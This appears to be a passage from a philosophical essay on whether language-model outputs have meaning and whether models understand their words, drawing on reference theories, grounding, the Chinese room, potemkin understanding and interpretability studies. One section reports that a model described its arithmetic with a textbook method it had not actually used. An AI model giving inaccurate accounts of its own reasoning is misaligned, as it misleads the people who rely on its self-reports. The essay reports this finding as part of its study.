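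Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern. The output of an AND gate is at high voltage only if both inputs are. But the gate computes "and" only if somebody has decided that high voltage stands for "true". If low voltage stands for "true", the same circuit computes "or". They conclude that a model's "and" means *and* only if the sentences it joins are already true or false, and they deny that those sentences are.

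Coelho Mollo and Millière are more sympathetic. Logical words don't stand for things in the world, so their roles may be all there is to their meanings. But the two philosophers think this is true of only a very small and special group of words.

If a model had the same latent variables as its users, conceptual-role theorists would have good reason to say that its words mean what ours do, because sharing latent variables is a large part of sharing conceptual roles. But the theory is most convincing for words like "and" and "every", which latent variables don't explain. It is less convincing for "water", because the word has the same role for Oscar and his double on Twin Earth, yet they use it to refer to different liquids.

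### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that some ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A logic student texts the same sentence. The student has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it, but the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

Luke is like Kripke's speaker whose only belief about Gödel was false. All Luke has read about Peano is a one-sentence article that made the same mistake, but he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

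This leads to the externalist argument that a language model's words can refer to things. A word can refer to something because of its history in a community, regardless of what its user knows. Language models learn from text made up of words with such histories. So if a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, its words refer to the same things ours do.

Mandelkern and Linzen think models look more like Luke than like the ants, because models take part in conversations in fairly ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have shown that models do belong. They also describe Izzy, who has lived his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. Izzy gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably say that he can refer to Peano too.

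The example of Izzy is a good answer to the view that isolation from the world rules out reference. It is less helpful against the view that reference requires intentions, because Izzy evidently wants to get out and so seems to have intentions.

On this view, shared latent variables do not directly affect what a word refers to. Luke's variable for Peano matches his teacher's variable for Gödel better than it matches the teacher's variable for Peano, yet his word refers to Peano. Shared variables could still matter indirectly, because a system with none of our concepts would struggle to hold a conversation and so would be a poor candidate for membership of the community.

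### Does anyone have to intend it?

Kripke requires people who pick up a name to intend to use it as others do. Language models can't meet this requirement if they have no intentions. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Steffen Koch assumes that they have none and argues that their words refer anyway.

According to Koch, when someone first picks up a name, something must ensure that they will go on using it as others have. In people, this is an intention. Their later uses require only that they haven't decided to use the name differently, since people usually say "Obama" without any particular intention about the name. Koch argues that a language model's design takes the place of the initial intention, because developers build models to use words just as the training texts use them. The names in a model's output therefore refer to the same people as the names in those texts. Koch extends the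 argument to words for kinds of things, but leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything.

Green agrees with the conclusion but rejects the argument for it. If a speaker mentioned Obama several times and then told us she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would start to doubt that she had referred to him. Yet she would meet Koch's condition for later uses. Green thinks reference requires an intention, though it may be implicit. Green also objects that causal chains don't explain words like "every".

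Green's own argument uses J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who speaks no Swahili could say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, and the sentence would still mean that the dog barks. Dust that settled in the shape of the same letters would not form words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their ordinary meanings, including "every".

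However, grammar doesn't determine which language the words belong to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language called English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If people wrote the same texts in English\*, a model that learned from them would have exactly the same weights. So the model's sensitivity to grammar can't be what makes its word "dog" mean *dog*. The natural explanation is that English speakers wrote the texts it learned from, which is similar to Koch's argument.

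A model's training texts seem to determine what its words refer to, though its developers' intentions may explain why it follows those texts. The developers want the model to use words as everyone else does, and that general wish covers names they have never heard, so one could say that they supply the intention the model lacks. But suppose they think "billion" means a million million, while nearly all the training texts use it for a thousand million. The model's word would surely mean a thousand million.

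Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has the same meaning as the original, although the machine intends nothing. They argue that a model's output also gets its meaning from human texts, because the model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use English\* to object that the model would be the same whatever the texts meant. But a photocopier would copy English\* just as well as English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. Their better objection is that models don't simply reproduce their inputs. A model can produce a sentence that nobody has written before, so no earlier writer's intentions settle what the whole sentence means.

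### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.

It follows that what language models produce is meaningless.

They support the need for intentions with a story about Sita, who mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can all see what it is, so they take her to be talking about the equipment. Even so, what she said seems to be false. Her intention determined what "bat" meant, although her listeners found another interpretation more natural.

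Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall if the speaker means tall for his age. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous within a single language, because the same string of letters could belong to many languages. For them, it is enough that Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", even if nothing in that process is conscious.

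Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models have nothing like this. The tokens that models process often don't correspond to meaningful units, and "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training only teaches a model which tokens tend to follow which. The same kind of network can also learn from protein data, and they think that nothing inside it indicates whether its vectors stand for words or amino acids.

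The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the first layer, before later layers adjust it to the context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research that found that in BERT, an older language model, the vectors for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different senses. They suggest that researchers could use such vectors to tell whether "kiwi" in a model's output means the fruit or the bird.

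The same finding weakens one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's answers to externalists. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad", so when its output gives a customer of that name his credit score, the name might refer to a famous boxer. But a model that adjusts its vectors to the context can represent the customer and the boxer differently.

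Shared latent variables would support the case for reference more here than anywhere else. If a model had Sita's two variables for bats, and the animal variable led it to produce the word, then by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard it would have something very like her implicit intention. They could reply that the model's variable isn't about anything, whereas Sita's is already about bats. That may be right, but the dispute would then be about the model's internal states rather than its words.

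They also have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful. They argue that readers automatically treat the text as if a competent speaker had produced it, which gives it "ersatz meaning". If a chatbot outputs "a bat is a mammal", readers can learn something by choosing the sensible interpretation, even though no interpretation is correct. On this view, a chatbot that gives someone the wrong dose of ibuprofen hasn't made a false statement, because it hasn't made a statement at all, but the reader is in just as much danger as if it had.

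### What are the internal states for?

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's vectors can have meanings that don't depend on anyone's interpretation. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and perceptions or movements | "Football" and the sight of a pitch |
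| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Asking someone to rephrase a remark |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | Looking up symptoms in a medical database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations with more representations. Harnad's solution has the same flaw, since it doesn't explain how the sensory representations connect with the world.

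Like Dretske, they hold that a state refers to something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing. A model's information about the world comes through human writers, but most people's information about enriched uranium is also second-hand. It is harder to explain how a model's states could have the function of carrying information about the world when the model learned to predict text.

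Their main answer relies on a later stage of training, in which people compare a model's answers and the developers adjust the model to give more of the preferred kind. If these people prefer accurate answers, the training strengthens the internal states that help produce them. Those states then have the function of tracking the facts.

Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a minor part of training determined whether a model's words have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether an output has meaning does not depend on how impressive it is. Simple organisms can have meaningful internal states without doing anything impressive.

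A more serious difficulty is that the judges can only reward what they believe. If they all thought that Peano had proved the theorem, they would strengthen the states that lead a model to say so. Those states might have the function of tracking the judges' opinions, just as Alice's cow variable might have been about cows or dark horses. Some training instead rewards a model for writing a computer program that passes a test. This removes the judges' opinions, but the states might then be about only the test rather than the problem.

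Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough for reference. There are far more descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation is more efficient for a model than memorising descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers found directions in its activations that corresponded to whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they edited the activations to change a square from the opponent's to the current player's, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

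Latent variables explain why a system that only predicts text would have a state that tracks the board, and that state can then acquire a function. But the model would be identical whether the same lists of moves came from people with a wooden board or from a program that picked legal moves at random. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the model uses a variable for the position in the game, but weaker evidence that the variable refers to anything outside the lists.

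On this theory, shared variables could never be enough for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a new network whose random starting numbers happen to match those of a fully trained model. It would have the same latent variables and answer questions the same way. They say its states would refer to nothing, because no learning had given them a function, though even a little training would start to provide one. People who reject Millikan's theory because of Alice's chance duplicate will probably reject this conclusion too.

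### Which Paris?

Rhee, a physicist, thinks the whole debate relies on too simple a picture of reference, as a link between one word and one thing. People may connect the word "Paris" with the capital of France, the home of the Louvre or the place where they spent a holiday. Rhee calls a person's structured set of such connections a referential profile. It includes ways of recognising the city, drawing conclusions about it, correcting mistakes and telling it apart from Paris, Texas. On this view, people's profiles need only overlap for them to communicate. Two students can discuss the same physics lesson, for example, even if one followed it by picturing a diagram and the other by working through the algebra.

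Rhee argues that models can inherit such profiles from human language, and uses the mathematics of training to explain how. Let $s_v$ be the score that the model gives to token $v$ after the text $x$, and let $y$ be the token that actually comes next. If $L=-\ln P(y\mid x)$ is the error that training reduces, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_v} = \begin{cases} P(v\mid x)-1 & \text{if } v=y,\\ P(v\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

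Suppose the next word after "Paris is the capital of" is "France", and the model gives "France" a probability of 60% and "Texas" 5%. Training pushes the score for "France" up with a strength of 0.4 and the score for "Texas" down with a strength of 0.05. After "Dallas and Paris are both in", training would instead push the score for "Texas" up. Over many texts, the model becomes sensitive to which profile fits each context.

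Rhee also cites a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The bridge's name reaches the model as several tokens, but amplifying that one feature steered the model's output towards the bridge. Rhee takes this as evidence that the model has a profile for the bridge as a whole. Rhee calls the resulting reference derivative because it depends on human practice.

Profiles fit the fact that people often agree about which birds are penguins but disagree about what penguins are most like. They also fit latent variables, especially condensation, which lets one of Alice's concepts correspond to a small group of Bob's. If reference depends on overlapping profiles, then the more variables a model shares with its users, the stronger the case that its words refer the way theirs do.

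But an overlap between two profiles doesn't determine what either profile is about. Almost everything in Luke's profile of Peano, for example, fits Gödel better. Profiles also don't remove the need for yes-or-no answers, because "Paris is north of London" is false if "Paris" refers to the French capital, however rich the speaker's profile is. Rhee accepts that causal chains connect words with things, so the proposal is best understood as adding to externalism an explanation of how a model selects among the things a word could refer to.

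### Pictures and robots

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) concludes that the representations of models that learn only from text don't refer to an external reality. One reason it gives is that these models can't perceive anything, so they can't identify what somebody means by "this chair". Luke's case is a good reason to doubt the conclusion for names, but it is more plausible for "this chair", because a model without a camera has no chair in view. A model that receives a photograph could use the phrase to refer to the chair in the picture.

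Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. They doubt that its states refer to things in the world, because its training rewarded only correct matches. This seems too strict, because captions usually describe what is in the picture. Rewarding correct matches should therefore favour states that track things such as chairs, at least as much as human judges favour states that track facts.

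These arguments are more convincing about robots. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and a robot carries them out. Nobody adjusts the language model according to whether the robot succeeds, so connecting it to a body doesn't change the function of its internal states. Other systems, such as RT-2, start from a model that has learned from text and images, and then learn which actions achieve a goal. If such a system keeps an internal state because it has helped the robot pick up cups, the state's function depends on the cups themselves, not only on what people have written about them.

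Pictures and actions also provide new observables. Pictures could give a model variables for shapes and shades that writers rarely describe, which would bring its concepts closer to those of sighted people. They wouldn't help it distinguish H₂O from XYZ, because the two liquids look the same in photographs.

Actions wouldn't help it distinguish them either, but they could still affect what its states refer to. Two identical robots could learn to fetch a drink, one on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, and all their latent variables would match. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about functions, one robot's state would still refer to H₂O and the other's to XYZ, because those are the liquids the robots learned to fetch.

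## Would having the right concepts amount to understanding the words?

Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, but a gardener might fairly say that he only half understood the word. So even if a word in a model's output refers to something, we can still ask how well the model understands the word. People who argue about this often have different kinds of understanding in mind.

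### Four kinds of understanding

The philosopher Diego Marconi divided competence with a word into two abilities. Inferential competence connects the word with other words, as when someone concludes from "Rex is a dog" that Rex is an animal. Referential competence connects it with things, as when someone picks out the dog in a photograph. Marconi noted that brain damage can impair one ability and largely spare the other. Someone blind from birth may know that scarlet is a bright red and that cardinals wear it, but can't pick out scarlet paint by sight.

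By "understanding a word", people sometimes also mean having an organised grasp of what it stands for. A child may memorise twenty facts about the heart, while a doctor sees how most of them follow from the heart being a pump. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) treats this kind of understanding as compression that helps with prediction. One objection is that some of the deepest understanding, such as a wise judge's, is hard to state as principles. The paper replies that wise people also judge well in unfamiliar situations, which is evidence of compression.

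Finally, there is conscious understanding, the experience of taking in what somebody means. You have it when you hear a sentence in your own language, but not in one you don't know.

Theories of latent variables can help explain the first three. If Alice learns that there is a dog behind the fence, her model assigns a higher probability to barking, which is an inference. Redundancy requires each observable to reveal the variable, so it accounts reasonably well for recognition if the observables include the sight or sound of dogs. Condensation favors minds that store general facts once and build specific ones on top of them, much as the doctor does.

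An ideal Bayesian who has the right variable never fails to draw a conclusion from it or apply it to a case. Real speakers often fail, so the theories can describe the information someone needs to understand a word, but not whether they can use that information when they need it.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, identifies the symbols by their shapes and follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He argued that a computer can't understand Chinese just by running a program, because he could run the same program without understanding a word.

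One of his examples was a story about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate it, people answer no, although the story doesn't mention whether he did. The room would give the same answer in Chinese.

The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders think he would be running a second mind whose understanding he didn't share, since he could answer the question about the hamburger in Chinese but not in English.

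Suppose we add a latent variable to the Chinese room in the form of a wooden counter. Following the rules, Searle slides the counter to the left when certain symbols arrive and to the right when others do, and he checks it before he answers. The counter turns out to be on the left whenever the customer in the story has eaten. If somebody secretly moves it from right to left, Searle's answers change to fit a story in which the customer enjoyed the meal.

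The counter gives defenders of the systems reply a specific part of the room to cite. It also distinguishes the room from the machine Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses intelligently by looking up every reply in a vast table. But Searle still has no idea what the counter is for, and he meant his argument to cover every possible program, so if the argument works against a room without the counter, adding one doesn't defeat it.

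The translation theorem doesn't help much either. Block's machine finds its place in the table by using a complete record of the conversation so far. That record is also a mediator, so the machine meets the theorem's conditions as well as the room does.

The room does seem to have inferential competence, but it lacks referential competence because it has no way to examine a hamburger. Searle thought that a camera would only supply more symbols. Whether those symbols could be about anything depends on the causal and functional theories of reference that philosophers have proposed. Much of the example's remaining force comes from its appeal to conscious understanding, since Searle can tell from his own experience that Chinese means nothing to him.

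*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that functionalists think the right organisation would produce consciousness in any material. Searle thought consciousness depends on the causal powers of physical mechanisms such as those in brains. The theorems about latent variables don't support either view. If Searle is right, a system's probabilities are irrelevant to whether it is conscious. If functionalists are right, organisation matters, but the translation theorem covers minds with very different organisations. David Chalmers, for instance, thinks current language models face obstacles to consciousness such as a lack of unified agency. Matching variables wouldn't give them unified agency.

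Researchers are very uncertain about whether future AI systems will have subjective experience. In one survey that Freire and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that such systems existed in 2024 and a 70% chance that they would exist by 2100.

### Can a model use what it can define?

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it rhymed "out" with "soft". It then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

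In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues use this example to introduce the term "potemkin", after the fake villages a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write bad haikus, so one question can reveal the mistake.

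Let an interpretation $f$ of a concept label every relevant example or definition as valid or invalid, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that, for every interpretation $f$ that a human might have,

$$f(x)=f^*(x)\text{ for all }x\in S \;\Rightarrow\; f=f^*.$$

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers a keystone, a set of questions that a person could get entirely right only by understanding the concept, but its interpretation $f$ still differs from the correct one, $f^*$. When this happens, exams designed for people are a poor guide to what the model understands.

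The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The table shows how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Average error | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
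| Decide whether something is an example | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The study reports the first average as 0.55, because it doubles the error on yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 1.

In another test, models produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, then later judged which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason step by step. This test is better evidence about a theory of latent variables because it doesn't depend on experts' opinions. If a single variable for slant rhyme controlled both the writing and the judging, the two should rarely conflict.

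A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study doesn't measure how people would do on the same tasks. Both objections are fair. The standard for a keystone is also extremely demanding. Anyone who defines slant rhyme perfectly but misjudges one pair of words has an interpretation other than $f^*$, so a definition is hardly ever a keystone for people.

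The anonymous critic who wrote the post also objects to the psychology examples, which came from 40 replies on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists labelled the replies, but whether a reply shows a particular bias is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. The critic is wrong to halve all the error rates, because the study doubled only those for yes-or-no questions. Despite these objections, the critic guesses that people would make fewer errors than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues also found that requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition made the models' later answers only slightly more reliable.

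The seven models are now well out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a related gap in newer models, between judging whether an answer is acceptable and listing the acceptable answers. On one kind of task, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing than at judging, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower. On a numerical task, GPT-5.1 nearly closed the gap, while Opus had a gap of 0.14. Both still had a large gap on computer code.

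Models newer than those in the 2025 study therefore still have uneven abilities, at least when they answer without reasoning first. But this particular gap is also common in people. Most English speakers can tell whether a given word rhymes with "out", though few could list every word that does, and we don't conclude that they fail to understand rhyme.

### What the mechanisms show

Looking inside a model can reveal whether it reached a good answer by a shortcut. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, a model has one internal feature that unites many descriptions of the same thing. At the next, it connects features in ways that reflect facts about the world, and can update those connections as the facts change. At the highest, it has a compact procedure that replaces a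 collection of memorised facts.

Any model that compresses text efficiently will have variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, so Beckmann and Queloz also require the model to use those variables. Claude 3.5 Haiku met this condition in a medical example. Researchers at Anthropic described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The description didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the model's features for it were active and contributed to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts.

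A disease is a standard example of a latent variable, since doctors infer it from some symptoms and use it to predict others. Claude seems to have done the same here, which is good evidence that it can draw inferences with medical terms and some evidence that its grasp of them is organised. But this is only one case, and the researchers' diagram of the model's reasoning was approximate.

The clearest example of the highest level is a small network that learned to add numbers and subtract 113 whenever the total reached 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers meant adding angles. For numbers $a$ and $b$, it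 gave each possible answer $c$ a score based on

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for several values of $k$, the number of times the numbers wrap around the circle. The table shows how this works for 55 + 71 with two illustrative values of $k$. The network itself used five.

| Possible answer | $k=1$ | $k=40$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0.998 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
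| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

With $k=1$ alone, 12 scores almost as well as 13, and with $k=40$ alone, 30 scores almost as well as 13. Only the correct answer gets the maximum score for both values of $k$.

Theories of latent variables mostly can't explain this kind of understanding. The two numbers determine the answer whether a network has memorised every sum or can calculate them, so the entropies are the same in both cases. The lamp with two switches is the same problem with 2 in place of 113, and it has no perfect condensation. To explain why the circles are better than a table, a theory needs to count the length of a procedure or the computation it takes.

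### One voice among many

In practice, models mix good procedures with bad ones. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the total was around 92 while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, use this case to explain potemkins. If separate mechanisms support explaining and doing, a model can fail at a task even though it contains a mechanism that could perform it. The mechanism may be inactive or misapplied, the model may not have had enough computation to use it, or other mechanisms may have outweighed it. Some language models, for example, failed almost completely at balancing brackets until researchers amplified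 their more reliable mechanisms, which brought accuracy close to 100%.

So GPT-4o's bad rhyme doesn't prove that it lacked the concept of rhyme, especially since it recognised the mistake. But Queloz and Beckmann haven't shown that a good mechanism was overridden, only that this could have happened. Researchers could test this in a model whose activations they can edit, by strengthening the features for rhyme while it writes and checking whether the poems improve.

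Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case correctly activates a sound mechanism and that mechanism controls the output. A mechanism is sound if its states match the structure of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the mechanism is, from its hold, which is how reliably the mechanism takes control. Matching latent variables would be evidence of depth, but the theorems give no information about hold.

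By this definition, a pocket calculator arguably understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann want the concept of understanding to help people decide when to trust an output, and people can trust a calculator's sums. But few people would say it knows what "plus" means, so their definition seems to capture something narrower than understanding a word.

### Would people pass?

Putnam could draw a few inferences about elms, but he couldn't have picked one out. Conversely, experienced chicken sexers can sort newly hatched chicks by sex without being able to explain how. Queloz and Beckmann also cite a 2002 study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, which found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices until they have to explain them.

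We normally count Putnam as knowing the word "elm" anyway, partly because he could rely on experts. Current language models easily meet this low standard for most English words. If knowing a word also requires applying it reliably and explaining it well, many people don't know many of the words they use. It would be unfair to hold models to a higher standard than people.

There is still good reason to test models more thoroughly than people. A person who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually follow it too, so a teacher learns a lot from one good explanation. The potemkin study and Claude's account of its own arithmetic show that inferring ability from a good explanation is riskier for models.

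A person can consciously understand a sentence about elms without knowing much about them. If someone had told Putnam that an elm had fallen on his car, he would have had the ordinary experience of understanding the sentence, despite his poor concept of an elm. A language model may have a far more detailed concept of elms than he did, but that detail is no evidence that it has any such experience.
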